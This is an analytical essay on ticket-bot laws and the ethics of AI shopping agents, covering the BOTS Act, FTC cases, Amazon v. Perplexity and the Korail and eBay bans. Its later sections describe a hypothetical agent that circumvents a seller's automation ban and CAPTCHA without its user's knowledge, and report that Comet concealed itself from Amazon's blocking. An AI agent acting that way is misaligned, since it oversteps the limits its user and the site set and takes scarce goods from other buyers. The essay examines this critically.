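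It also changes the comparison with the bootleg recordings of Elvis Presley. The record company had no claim partly because the bootlegger had not stopped Presley from performing his contract with it. But if the hall promised to run a particular kind of sale, the man with the software did stop it from keeping that promise.

But unlike the baker, who promised the girl a particular cake, the hall promised nobody a ticket. It may have promised only to do its best to keep software out. If so, it kept its word even though one program got through, and the man did not make it break any promise. The other buyers' complaint about him would then have to rest on fair play. The argument from the hall's promise also fails if the hall was careful to promise nothing, and a seller that has read the FTC's complaint may well word its next notice that way.

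## Whom the law treats as the victim

Buyers may still hope the law protects them when a hall has been careful to promise them nothing. Several governments now punish people who use software to get around ticket limits. One way to compare these laws is to ask whose interest they protect, who may bring a case, and who gets any money recovered. These are often different people.

### The Wiseguy Tickets prosecution

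In March 2010, federal prosecutors in New Jersey announced charges against four men behind Wiseguy Tickets, a company that bought tickets with bots and sold them to brokers. They alleged that the company had acquired more than 1.5 million tickets and made over $25 million. It got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on sale to the public for one Bruce Springsteen concert.

Congress had not yet passed a law against ticket bots, so the prosecutors used older laws against computer hacking and wire fraud, which is fraud committed by phone or over the internet. The indictment had 43 counts: one for conspiracy, 19 for accessing computers without permission, six for damaging them and 17 for wire fraud.

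Prosecutors treated the ticket sellers as the victims in these charges. Wire fraud means using deception to get someone's money or property, and here the sellers owned the tickets and were the ones deceived. According to TicketNews, the indictment accused the company of impersonating "thousands of individual ticket buyers" to get past the sellers' security. The hacking laws used in the case protect whoever controls the computers. The title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010) also identifies a seller as the party defrauded.

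When the prosecutors spoke to the press, however, they talked about fans. Paul Fishman, the US Attorney, said, "The public thought it had a fair shot," and that the defendants had cheated people out of it. An FBI official called the scheme a way "to cheat the public". The Department of Justice said sellers had kept bots out and limited purchases to give people fair access to tickets. So fans were part of the reason for the rules, but the charges did not depend on anyone having wronged them.

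The defence also thought any complaint belonged to Ticketmaster. The Lincoln Daily News (2010) reports that Mark Rush, a lawyer for Wiseguy co-owner Kenneth Lowson, told the court the dispute belonged in a civil case. "This isn't Ticketmaster versus Wiseguy, but perhaps it should be," he said. He pointed out that Congress had not made ticket scalping a crime and asked, "What if they hired 100,000 people" to go on the site. A Maryland judge had to answer a similar question 16 years later.

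The digital-rights group EFF objected to the hacking charges for a different reason. According to EFF, the prosecutors' theory was that buying tickets by automated means was a computer crime because it broke Ticketmaster's terms of service. EFF argued that this would let any website make something a crime by banning it in its terms. On that theory, the man in the ticket case would also be a criminal, although he wanted only one seat and paid for it.

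In October 2010 the judge let the hacking charges go to trial so that the court could hear more of the facts, EFF reported. Elefant (2018) writes in *Beyond the Bots* that a plea deal removed the wire fraud counts and left a single count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The trial never took place, so no jury had to decide who the victims were.

U2, not Wiseguy, apologised to the fans. Elefant recounts that when the band collected an award at the 2005 Grammys, its drummer, Larry Mullen, apologised to fans who had failed to get tickets "due to circumstances beyond our control". Lowson later said that the band had apologised because of his company, which then took all the good tickets in the second round of sales as well.

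### What the BOTS Act forbids

The U.S. Congress passed the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) without opposition. The Act's stated aim, "to ensure equitable consumer access to tickets for any given event", concerns buyers rather than sellers.

The Act forbids circumventing a security measure or other technological control on a ticket site if the seller uses that control to enforce a posted limit on how many tickets a person may buy or to protect posted rules about the order in which people may buy them. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

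This wording roughly matches the distinction between rules that allocate tickets and rules that protect the seller. Purchase limits and rules about purchasing order both help decide who gets a ticket. A control that only keeps the servers running, or keeps buyers looking at advertisements, falls outside the Act. Congress would have had no reason to leave those controls out if it had mainly wanted to protect ticket companies' control over their websites.

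The ban on circumvention doesn't depend on profit or on the number of tickets. The man in the ticket case bought only one, so he didn't exceed a limit, and he went to the concert himself. But if the hall posted rules about the order in which people could buy tickets and used a CAPTCHA to protect that order, he would break the ban by using his software. He fits neither of the two exceptions, which are for investigating violations and for security research.

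The Act may not apply to him because the hall may be too small. It covers only events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and the hall may have no seats beyond the 100 it put on sale. The Act also leaves out most other scarce goods. When a reader asked in 2017 whether it applied to bus, train and airline tickets, the FTC replied that it applied only to concerts, plays, sporting events and similar scheduled activities.

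### Who can enforce it

The FTC enforces the Act, which treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. A state's attorney general, or another consumer-protection officer authorised by the state, can also sue on behalf of residents. The state can ask a court for an order to stop the conduct and for "damages, restitution, or other compensation" for those residents. But while the FTC has a case open against someone, no state can sue that person under the Act over the same violation.

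The BOTS Act does not give individual buyers a right to sue, and American courts are unlikely to infer one. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people can sue under a federal statute only if Congress intended to let them. It added that a statute worded around the people it regulates, rather than the people it protects, does not suggest that intent. The BOTS Act is worded this way, since it prohibits certain conduct by "any person."

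A buyer who thinks a bot took her ticket can therefore report it and hope that the authorities act. In May 2017 a woman wrote to the FTC that two concerts had sold out in seconds while she waited in an online queue, and that hundreds of seats were on resale sites within minutes at more than twice the price. A staff member told her to file a complaint with the agency, which had no category for such complaints, or with her state's attorney general.

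State laws may offer the fan more. By 2018, according to Elefant, fifteen states had passed or proposed laws to punish the use of ticket bots and give a civil remedy to anyone it injured. But a seller whose site slowed down could claim to be injured as easily as a fan could. The fan would also have to show what she had lost, which is hard if she was one of 900 people who would have gone without a ticket anyway.

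Sellers don't need the Act, because they can sue under their own contracts and copyrights. Ticketmaster did so in its own name against the broker that bought *Hamilton* tickets. In *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. Prestige Entertainment Inc. et al.*, Judge Otis Wright of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to dismiss the company's amended complaint. A seller keeps whatever it wins in such a case.

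### FTC v. Key Investment Group

Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, sued the FTC in July 2025, the month before the agency sued it. In its complaint, the broker disputed the FTC's view that buying through several accounts circumvents a seller's controls (Key Investment Group, 2025). It argued that this view would stretch the Act to cover the rest of the resale market and an unknown number of other people.

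The FTC alleges that the company and its associates created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, many of them under invented names. They allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to Taylor Swift's concert on 25 March 2023, which had a six-ticket limit, and made about $119,000 reselling them. For a Springsteen concert with a four-ticket limit, they allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets.

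The company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to the Swift concert. At six tickets per account it could have bought 294, so it may have stayed within the limit on every account. The limit would still have failed in its purpose, because if the company had bought only six tickets as a single buyer, the other 267 would have been enough for 44 more orders of six. The Springsteen purchases averaged about five and a half tickets per account, which is over that concert's limit even if each account counts as a separate person.

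The total is less clear. Judge George Russell's opinion refers to more than 107,265 tickets bought between November 2022 and December 2023, and about $5.7 million in revenue. For the same period, AJC (2025), an Atlanta newspaper, reported the FTC's figure of at least 379,776 tickets, which cost the company nearly $57 million and sold for about $64 million. The smaller count may include only some of the purchases. The opinion's "revenue" looks more like profit, because it comes to about $20,900 for the 1,530 Springsteen tickets, or less than $14 each.

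Key Investment asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that it doesn't use bots. Judge Russell refused in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), an opinion filed on 29 April in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. He held that the Act "unambiguously applies" to any person, that the word "bots" appears only in its short title, and that a title cannot narrow a statute's plain words. He added that people working together could do the same harm as software. This roughly answers the question about hiring 100,000 people, at least for a seller that limits how many tickets each person can buy.

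Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, filed a brief against Key Investment's reading. They wrote that bots had been a significant concern, but that the root problem was scalpers who cheated "at the expense of the ordinary American consumer". Russell thought the text was clear enough without this history, but found that the history supported the same reading.

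The company also argued that it couldn't have circumvented Ticketmaster's controls because Ticketmaster condoned its conduct. Russell answered that the Act applies no matter how vigorously a seller enforces its policies, as one would expect of a law meant to protect buyers.

But Russell left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned or encouraged the purchases. He said this was a question of fact for discovery (the exchange of evidence) and summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a trial is needed. So the ruling doesn't settle whether a seller's permission is a defence. Russell also postponed the arguments about whether the company's methods, including its use of many accounts, were circumvention.

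Russell rejected the company's constitutional objections. The company had argued that the Act was too vague for people who don't use bots to know it covered them, but he found the words "any person" clear enough. It had also argued that Congress would have needed to use clearer language to give an agency so much power, but he thought the Act too narrow in scope to raise that problem.

The ruling only lets the case against Key Investment go ahead, as in the FTC's suit against Live Nation. It does not establish that Key Investment broke the law, and the District Court acknowledged that the agency might still fail to prove its allegations.

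In the opinion's account of the FTC's case, consumers pay resale prices for tickets they might otherwise have bought at the posted price. Russell said that the law "aims to stop exorbitant ticket prices on secondary websites". By that description, the victims are people who bought from a reseller. They don't include someone who missed out in the sale and stayed at home, or anyone who lost a seat to the man in the ticket case, because he didn't resell it. The Act's stated aim, equitable access to tickets, covers all these people.

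### Penalties and refunds

According to AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026), the FTC had enforced the Act only once before a presidential order on ticketing in March 2025. That action was against three New York brokers. The FTC announced a judgment against them of more than $31 million but suspended all but $3.7 million because they couldn't pay.

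The July 2026 settlement with Elite Events, a broker near Augusta, Georgia, followed the same pattern. The FTC alleged that the company evaded purchase limits for more than 2,400 events. It allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to one Metallica concert with a six-ticket limit, paying $50 to $270 each and reselling them for $100 to $400. People apparently did much of the buying, since the company allegedly employed hundreds of agents.

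Elite Events and its owners agreed to a penalty of more than $10.7 million but will pay only $300,000 unless they turn out to have lied about their finances. The $300,000 is less than $3 for each of the more than 100,000 tickets the FTC says they acquired, according to AJC. They also accepted a permanent ban on getting around ticket limits. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the settlement doesn't establish what they did.

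Civil penalties go to the government, so none of the $300,000 goes to fans who missed the Metallica concert or paid $400 for a seat. The FTC presents these cases as defending fans' chance to buy "at fair prices", but it doesn't have to find the fans or work out what each of them lost.

The FTC might be able to get money for some of them. It told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the Supreme Court had closed off its usual way of recovering money for consumers in cases about unfair or deceptive practices. But another part of the FTC Act, section 19, lets the agency seek refunds and damages when someone breaks one of its rules, and the BOTS Act treats a violation as a breach of such a rule. In the Key Investment case, though, the agency asked for penalties and an order to stop.

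Even if there were refunds, someone would have to decide who should get them. In a later case, the FTC accuses REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, of buying more than 18.5 million tickets and making at least $120.8 million by reselling them. New Santa Ana's *Feds sue So. California ticket broker over alleged $120.8M ticket resale scheme* treats that profit as the best estimate of what consumers lost, about $6.53 a ticket, and notes that the allegations remain unproven.

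Measuring the harm to fans by the broker's profit leaves out everyone who didn't get a ticket. A woman who wanted to see Beyoncé but couldn't afford the resale price added nothing to that profit, so her loss counts as zero. The measure also counts a man who gladly paid $50 over face value as having lost $50, though he may have preferred that to a one-in-ten chance at the original price. The choice of measure may not matter in practice, because no fan may be compensated through the suit. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits* reports that it does not currently set up any way for consumers to claim compensation.

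### Ticket rules outside the United States

Directive 2019/2161, which European Union member states have had to apply since May 2022, added a form of ticket resale to the EU's list of commercial practices that are always unfair. A trader may not resell event tickets to consumers if it bought them by using automated means to get around a limit on the number of tickets or any other purchase rule.

The man in the ticket case is not a trader and resold nothing, so this rule doesn't apply to him. It also wouldn't apply to a broker that broke the limits entirely by hand, although Russell reads the BOTS Act as covering such a broker.

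The same directive gives consumers more than the BOTS Act does. Member states must let consumers harmed by unfair practices obtain remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Someone who bought a ticket from a trader that used bots fits this description well. A person who lost the original sale and never dealt with the reseller would find these remedies much harder to use, because she has no contract to end or price to reduce.

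Britain's Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018 make it an offence to use software intending to buy more tickets than the seller's limit allows, for financial gain. The man intended neither to exceed a limit nor to profit. The offence protects people who want tickets at the original price, but the penalty is a fine paid to the state.

In *Botlar milyarlarca dolarlık karaborsa yarattı*, the Turkish newspaper Dünya reports that South Korea has also moved to restrict automated ticket buying for resale. Other governments have acted over goods the BOTS Act doesn't cover. According to Dünya, Chinese officials held talks with 12 companies, including Tencent and Didi, after public anger about train tickets. It also reports that Turkey's trade ministry opened investigations into seven companies over bots in visa applications.

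| Law | Whose interest it protects | Who may bring a case | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud and hacking laws, as used against Wiseguy | Ticket sellers | Federal prosecutors | The government, through fines |
| A seller's contract and copyright | The seller | The seller | The seller |
| BOTS Act, federal cases | Consumers who want access to tickets | The FTC | The government, through civil penalties; consumers if a court orders refunds |
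| BOTS Act, state cases | Residents of the state | The attorney general or another authorised official | Residents, if a court awards compensation |
| EU Directive 2019/2161 | Consumers, above all those who buy from resellers | Public authorities and others whom national law allows, including harmed consumers | The state, through fines; consumers, through compensation |
| UK 2018 regulations | People who want tickets at the original price | Prosecutors | The state, through fines |

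The newer laws protect buyers rather than sellers, but a buyer who merely misses out on a purchase can rarely enforce them herself. The European and British rules also target people who make money from tickets. Of the laws written specifically for ticket sales, only the BOTS Act is worded broadly enough to cover someone who uses software to get a single seat for himself.

### What a public penalty leaves open

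These laws give most losing buyers no right to sue, but that doesn't mean nobody owes those buyers anything. If a man punches a stranger, the state prosecutes him and keeps the fine. It does the same if he drops litter on a beach. He has plainly wronged the stranger, but he hasn't wronged each person who later walks along the beach, even if the litter spoils the view. So knowing who prosecutes and who keeps the fine isn't enough to determine whether a buyer who uses a bot wrongs the losing buyers.

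One reason to leave enforcement to a public agency is that the sums at stake are small. Another is that a fan usually can't tell that a bot beat her, let alone whose bot it was. Both reasons would apply equally if the man had wronged all 999 of his fellow buyers.

A more promising approach may be to ask whom the law is meant to protect. The English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874) shows how courts use that question. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and waves washed some of the sheep overboard. Their owner sued and lost because the pens were meant to prevent the spread of disease, not to keep animals from falling into the sea. Similarly, if the BOTS Act existed only to keep resale prices down, a fan who lost a seat to a buyer who used it himself would have suffered a loss that the Act was not meant to prevent.

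The Act's stated aim of "equitable consumer access" resolves that difficulty for her, because a fan shut out of a sale has lost that access. But English courts also ask whether Parliament meant to give people in the protected group a right to sue, and they often decide that it didn't.

This is true in morality as well as in law. Suppose a city bans fast-food shops near schools to protect children's health, and one opens there illegally. It would be strange for the owner to apologise to each child who walks past. The council could want children to be healthier overall without thinking that any particular child had a claim against the shop. Congress may likewise have wanted a ticket market that works better for consumers, without deciding what one buyer owes another.

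A law can create a moral claim that didn't exist before. Until a town marks a pedestrian crossing, drivers owe people at the roadside ordinary care but don't have to stop to let them cross. Once the crossing is marked, drivers owe it to anyone waiting there to stop, even though that person can't sue a driver who fails to and any fine goes to the state. The BOTS Act may similarly have given each ticket buyer a moral claim to equal treatment in the sale.

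The best evidence for this is that states can recover compensation for their residents. On Jonker's account, redress should go to the people to whom the duty was owed, and Congress chose to let residents receive it. But a legislature may also order compensation just because it is a sensible way to spread a loss. The comparison with a crossing is also imperfect, because drivers and pedestrians both know what the stripes mean, while many ticket buyers have probably never heard of the Act and know only what the hall told them.

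The Act can also apply to people who wrong nobody. Its ban appears to cover a blind buyer who uses software to get past a visual puzzle that enforces a ticket limit, even if she then waits her turn and buys only one ticket. The Act has no exception for her, though disability law might protect her.

If buyers have claims against one another, those claims can't come from the Act, because it doesn't cover every venue. It would apply to a man who used software to jump the line for tickets to a room that holds 250 people, but not if the room held 150. The people in both lines would have waited just as patiently, under the same notice about software, and lost the same thing to him. Yet if their claims came from the Act, he would have wronged only those waiting for the larger room.

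## An AI agent that breaks the rules for one ordinary buyer

The man in the ticket case had to find a program and set it up, and he knew what it was for. Someone using an AI agent doesn't need to do or know any of this. Suppose Nora tells the agent on her phone to get her one ticket for Saturday. It goes to the hall's sale page, gets around the ban on automation and pays with her card, and she goes to the concert. She has never resold anything, and she may not know about the ban.

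People already send agents on errands like this. The Korea Times' *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows, as S. Korean companies restrict Pickle app* (2026) reports that Pickle, an app that books restaurants and shops online for its users, had more than 540,000 downloads in South Korea in November 2026. Pickle also offered to watch sold-out trains for cancelled seats and book them, according to the Korean journalist 현 (2026), in *AI 에이전트로 티켓·체험단 선점?*

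### What is left of each complaint

Much of the anger about ticket bots is about resale, and Nora doesn't resell her ticket. Nobody pays a markup because of her, and an artist who kept the price low for ordinary fans has an ordinary fan in the seat. The European and British rules on ticket bots don't cover her, though the BOTS Act might.

The other buyers lose the same thing they lost to the man, because what Nora does with the ticket makes no difference to someone else who wanted it.

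The hall also has a small complaint. If Nora ticked the box when she opened her account, she promised not to buy by automated means, and she can break that promise by using an agent, just as she could by running her own program.

The complaints about fair play and cheating depend more on what Nora knew. If she knew about the ban and sent the agent anyway, she relied on other people's restraint just as the man did. If she didn't know, she still gained from their restraint, but she didn't knowingly exempt herself from the rule. Her position is then much like that of a marathon runner whose trainer slips a stimulant into her water bottle. The runner hasn't cheated, though the organisers may still take back her medal. Nora likewise deserves little blame, but the hall could fairly cancel her ticket, and once she learns what happened, she can't innocently send the agent to the next sale.

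A small scandal in October 2026 shows how people judge a single user. *“KTX 매크로 잘 썼는데 막혔네” 대통령 직속 AI위원 논란…해명은?* (권, 2026) reports that a visiting professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, posted about a program he had made to book seats on KTX, the country's high-speed trains. He wrote that he had used it happily for months until the railway blocked it. Critics said this went against the railway's efforts to keep booking fair. He deleted the post and said he had used the program only to check for seats, never to book one.

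Nobody in this account accuses him of reselling tickets or taking more than his share. Part of the fuss was probably about his place on a presidential committee on AI, so it doesn't clearly show what people think of ordinary users. His defence is also weaker than it sounds, because although checking doesn't take a seat from anyone, a passenger who learns at once that a seat has come free has a head start on someone refreshing the page by hand, even if he then presses the button himself.

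### Amazon's complaint was its own

Whether Nora's fellow buyers have a complaint also depends on the kind of sale. The best-known lawsuit about a shopping agent involved a shop where most items don't run out.

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion (FindLaw's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*), the agent sends pictures of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and objected again afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have the agent identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

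Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case proceeds. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Chesney had indicated that the case was close, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission and without Amazon's.

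The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused it in March. The court vacated it on 4 August.

The court based its decision mainly on who had accessed Amazon's computers, but it also considered the harm Amazon claimed. Amazon said its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. It feared losing customers' goodwill if the agent chose a poor price or delivery option, and it pointed to security risks. The judges found the evidence about goodwill and security weak. They doubted, for instance, that people who had chosen to use the agent would blame Amazon for the agent's mistakes.

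These harms fall on Amazon or on the agent's own users. It is hard to see how other shoppers are harmed, since if Comet buys a kettle for one customer, Amazon still has kettles to sell to the rest. Perplexity replied that Amazon was really protecting its advertising and upselling. If so, the ban resembles a cinema's ban on outside food, and a customer who breaks it wrongs only the shop, and only slightly.

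But if Amazon had 500 of a new games console and 5,000 people waiting for it, a customer whose agent got round the same ban would be taking a console that someone else was trying to buy.

### Train seats and free samples

Korail, South Korea's national railway, has too few seats for some trains. In November 2026 it blocked Pickle from its booking system, and it has said that unapproved automation "could undermine fair access to ticket reservations for ordinary users". The Korea Times' *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns* (2026) reports that statement along with Korail's other reasons, security and privacy. The concern for other passengers predates Pickle. 전's 2025 article *최신 기술에 정책 개선까지…코레일 “승차권 부당거래 꼭 잡는다”* describes automated booking as widely blamed for taking away ordinary passengers' chances to book.

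The fashion retailer Musinsa has both kinds of rule. Its general notice on automated services, quoted in The Korea Times, refers to "real user experience" and to protecting personal and account information. But Musinsa also stopped agents from signing up for its product trials, in which selected customers try out goods. A company official said that when someone uses irregular means to get in first, customers who apply in the normal way lose chances. So Musinsa might have a complaint if an agent got round the rules to buy a sweater that was in stock, but if the agent did so to win a trial place, the other applicants would have a complaint too.

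A seller may have several motives for blocking agents, and it chooses which to publish. Industry officials quoted in The Korea Times' *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping* (2026) think that Naver and Coupang, two of South Korea's largest shopping platforms, keep agents out partly because they depend on search advertising and customer data. But a block can protect other buyers even when the seller's motives are mixed. Even if Korail also had commercial reasons for its block, dropping it would change who gets the last seats on a full train.

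A better reason to doubt Korail is that on 2 December it agreed to give official access to agents from three government-backed groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. If agents are unfair to people who book by hand, these might seem unfair too.

That depends on what the official agents do. Pressian's *코레일, AI에 말하면 열차 예매까지…15일 서비스 출시* describes a service, due on 15 December, in which a passenger says where and when she wants to travel, the AI finds suitable trains, and she chooses one and pays. This saves her some typing, which is a much smaller advantage than having a program watch for cancelled seats all night. Korail can also change how the official connection works if it favours the people using it too much. Because Korail has announced the exception publicly, a passenger who uses it is like a shopper at an express checkout.

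A startup official complained to The Korea Times that young companies may not get the same access as the three groups. He may well be right, but unfair treatment of developers by Korail would not give a Pickle user permission to go ahead of other passengers.

### eBay's ban on buying agents

eBay's stated reasons lie somewhere between Amazon's and Korail's. The user agreement that took effect on 20 February 2026 banned "buy-for-me agents" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay had given permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old clause beside the new one. The old clause already banned robots and "other automated means", so eBay was spelling out an existing ban more than inventing a new one. Another version of the agreement took effect on 28 June, according to ConductAtlas' *eBay User Agreement*.

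eBay explained its policy in a statement quoted in CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. The rules keep interactions "predictable and safe", it said, so that eBay can protect buyers and sellers, apply usage limits and provide a reliable experience. Buyers appear in this explanation, but as people who might have a bad time on the site. It doesn't mention their chances of getting an item that somebody else also wants.

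Yet many things on eBay are scarcer than a concert ticket, because there is only one of them. If a seller auctions an old guitar, an agent that bids $200 for its user beats a man who types in $190. He has little reason to complain, since he would have lost to the same bid from a person. If the seller offers the guitar at a fixed price, the first buyer to pay gets it, so an agent that finds the listing at three in the morning wins by speed and constant attention, like one that watches for train seats.

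A man who loses the guitar this way has a case, but a weaker one than a KTX passenger's. He knew that eBay banned agents, and he searched by hand while somebody else ignored the ban. But eBay hadn't told him the ban was meant to give people like him a chance, so he has less reason than the passenger to see the other buyers as holding back for one another's sake.

Coupang's new terms come closer to mentioning the shopper who misses out. Besides requiring written approval for agents, Coupang says it may restrict tools that disrupt other users' normal access. That plainly covers software that slows down the site for everyone. Buying the last item faster than anyone else may not count, since other users could still reach the page and find the item gone.

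### The user or the developer

If the other buyers have a complaint, it may be against Nora, the company that made her agent, or both. The Ninth Circuit had to answer a similar but narrower question, who had accessed Amazon's computers, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation.

The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help. The user's browser connected to Amazon's servers. The agent read the page that the browser had already loaded and exchanged messages with Perplexity's servers, which never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also reasoned that the agent couldn't be the one accessing Amazon, because "whoever" means a person and the agent, "however advanced", is a tool. They applied the same reasoning to the California law.

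The rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, also supported this reading, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and they doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the lower court. They said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site. They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking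 Decision* (2026) lists contract, interference with property and copyright law's ban on circumvention among the claims the court didn't decide. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop's servers directly.

An older ticket case supports the opposite conclusion. In comments on McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 suit against RMG, a company that supplied software to ticket brokers. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG, and Ticketmaster still won against RMG on several grounds. He asks whether the Perplexity ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether the RMG case implies that Amazon should beat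 Perplexity on some other ground.

Whose computer sent the request shouldn't decide who is morally responsible. If Perplexity moved its agent from the customer's laptop to its own computer, the answer under the CFAA could change, but a person who lost a scarce item to the agent would still have lost it in the same way, to the same customer, because of the same decisions. The rule of lenity doesn't settle moral responsibility either. It is a good reason not to imprison someone when a statute is unclear, but people often owe an apology for things no court should punish.

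Perplexity argued that its agent has no intentions apart from what its user tells it to do, and compared it to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. The comparison fits when the user has chosen how to do something as well as what to do. A browser that fills in Nora's address only types what she would have typed herself. But if she asks for a ticket and the agent decides to get round a ban to buy it, the comparison doesn't fit, because she didn't choose that method.

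A taxi ride is a closer analogy. If a passenger says she is late and the driver drives on the pavement, we blame the driver. We also blame the passenger if she told him to do it, or if she chose the firm because she knew its drivers always do this. An AI agent can't owe anyone an apology or pay for the damage, so the driver's share of the blame has to go to the people who decided how the agent would behave.

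Nora's share of the blame depends on what she knew and what she asked for. If she knew about the ban and told the agent to get a ticket "whatever it takes", she is as responsible as the man who ran his own program. The same is true if the agent told her that the hall bans automation and asked whether to go on, and she said yes. If the agent said nothing, most of the blame belongs to its developer.

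The developer is also in a much better position to know the rules. As Goldman points out, checking that they had permission to visit every service they use would be a heavy burden on ordinary people. An agent makes that worse because it can visit twenty shops in a few minutes. The developer can decide in advance what the agent will do when it meets a ban or a CAPTCHA, and it makes that decision for all its users at once. Pickle had more than 400,000 monthly users in South Korea about 40 days after its launch, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). If an agent with that many users got round a booking rule for one in a hundred of them each month, each of those people would be responsible for one seat and the developer for 4,000.

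It is harder to say what kind of duty the developer breaks. It didn't want a ticket, so it wasn't taking part in the sale and accepted nothing from the people buying by hand. But a firm that sells fake disabled parking badges wrongs disabled drivers even if it doesn't own a car, because it helps its customers take those drivers' spaces. A developer that builds an agent to get round allocation rules, or knows that its agent does so and does nothing to stop it, helps its users in the same way. The comparison overstates the case against most developers, though, because agents, unlike fake badges, have many honest uses.

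In practice, sellers tend to hold the user responsible. 현 reports that Korail can permanently suspend a passenger's membership account for repeated blocked attempts. That is harsh on a passenger who didn't know what the agent was doing, though she is the one who would have got the seat.

### Rules for the agents

Developers have dealt with sellers in different ways. Perplexity kept its agent out of Amazon's control, while OpenAI announced partnerships with Musinsa, the grocery service Kurly and several other Korean companies. Naver blocked Pickle from signing in on users' behalf but lets people buy through OpenAI's agent. In each case, the developer and the seller settle, or fail to settle, what the seller will allow, without involving the other customers.

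If a developer's only instruction to its agent is to respect a site's terms, that will usually protect other customers too, because the agent will stay out of sales that ban automation. But the seller can remove this protection. A ticket company that profits from resale could quietly approve an agent, whose users would then get ahead of people who still believed in the ban, even though the agent was following its instructions.

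The same instruction can be too strict for a blind user whose agent could get her past a visual puzzle. An agent that respected the site's terms would leave her unable to enter the site, even if she would then have waited her turn.

A rule that mentioned other customers could treat these cases differently. It might tell the agent not to get its user a scarce item by breaking a rule that other people are keeping, whatever the seller says in private. In an ordinary sale, the agent could fill in the forms, stop at the test for human buyers and hand the screen to its user. The rule would require some judgment, because an agent can't always tell whether an item is scarce. When it can't tell, it could ask Nora, which would take a few seconds and at least let her know what she was choosing.

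### When more buyers have agents

Suppose 1,000 buyers want 100 tickets, and an AI agent makes its user three times as likely to get one as a person clicking by hand. If only one buyer has an agent, it helps that buyer and barely reduces anyone else's chances. As more buyers get agents, each user gains less and those without agents lose more.

| Buyers with an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
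|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 900 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | – |

The first person to use an agent triples her chance. By the time 900 people use one, each of them has barely more than the 10% chance everyone had at the start. The people without agents are worse off than ever, and each could still triple her chance by using one. The first user and the 900th therefore have different excuses, because the first wanted more than an equal chance and the 900th may only want her old chance back.

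The fair-play complaint is strongest when most buyers could send an agent and few do. Once an agent comes free with a phone, a woman who clicks by hand because the hall asked her to is giving up a real advantage. But her complaint is weaker if most other buyers use their agents, because few of the people she helps by holding back are doing the same.

South Korea may be near that point. Pickle's 400,000 monthly users are less than 1% of the population, and many of them presumably never use it for trains. The claim that everybody there books by agent is therefore false in late 2026, and a passenger who books by hand hasn't agreed to a new custom.

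The number of automated attempts seems to be growing. According to 전, Korail was blocking about 16,000 a day in 2025. 권 gives a total of 17 million from July 2025 to August 2026, or roughly 40,000 a day. Part of the increase may come from better detection. We also can't tell from these figures how many passengers use automated programs, because a single program can make thousands of attempts.

Agents matter most for cancelled seats. Korail raised its charges for late refunds of weekend tickets to make people give up unwanted seats sooner, and passengers returned an average of 3,254 more seats a day in time for resale, the capacity of 3.4 extra trains. If agents watch the system constantly while passengers without them check during their lunch break, most of these seats will go to people with agents, although Korail changed the charges so that anyone who needed a seat could get one.

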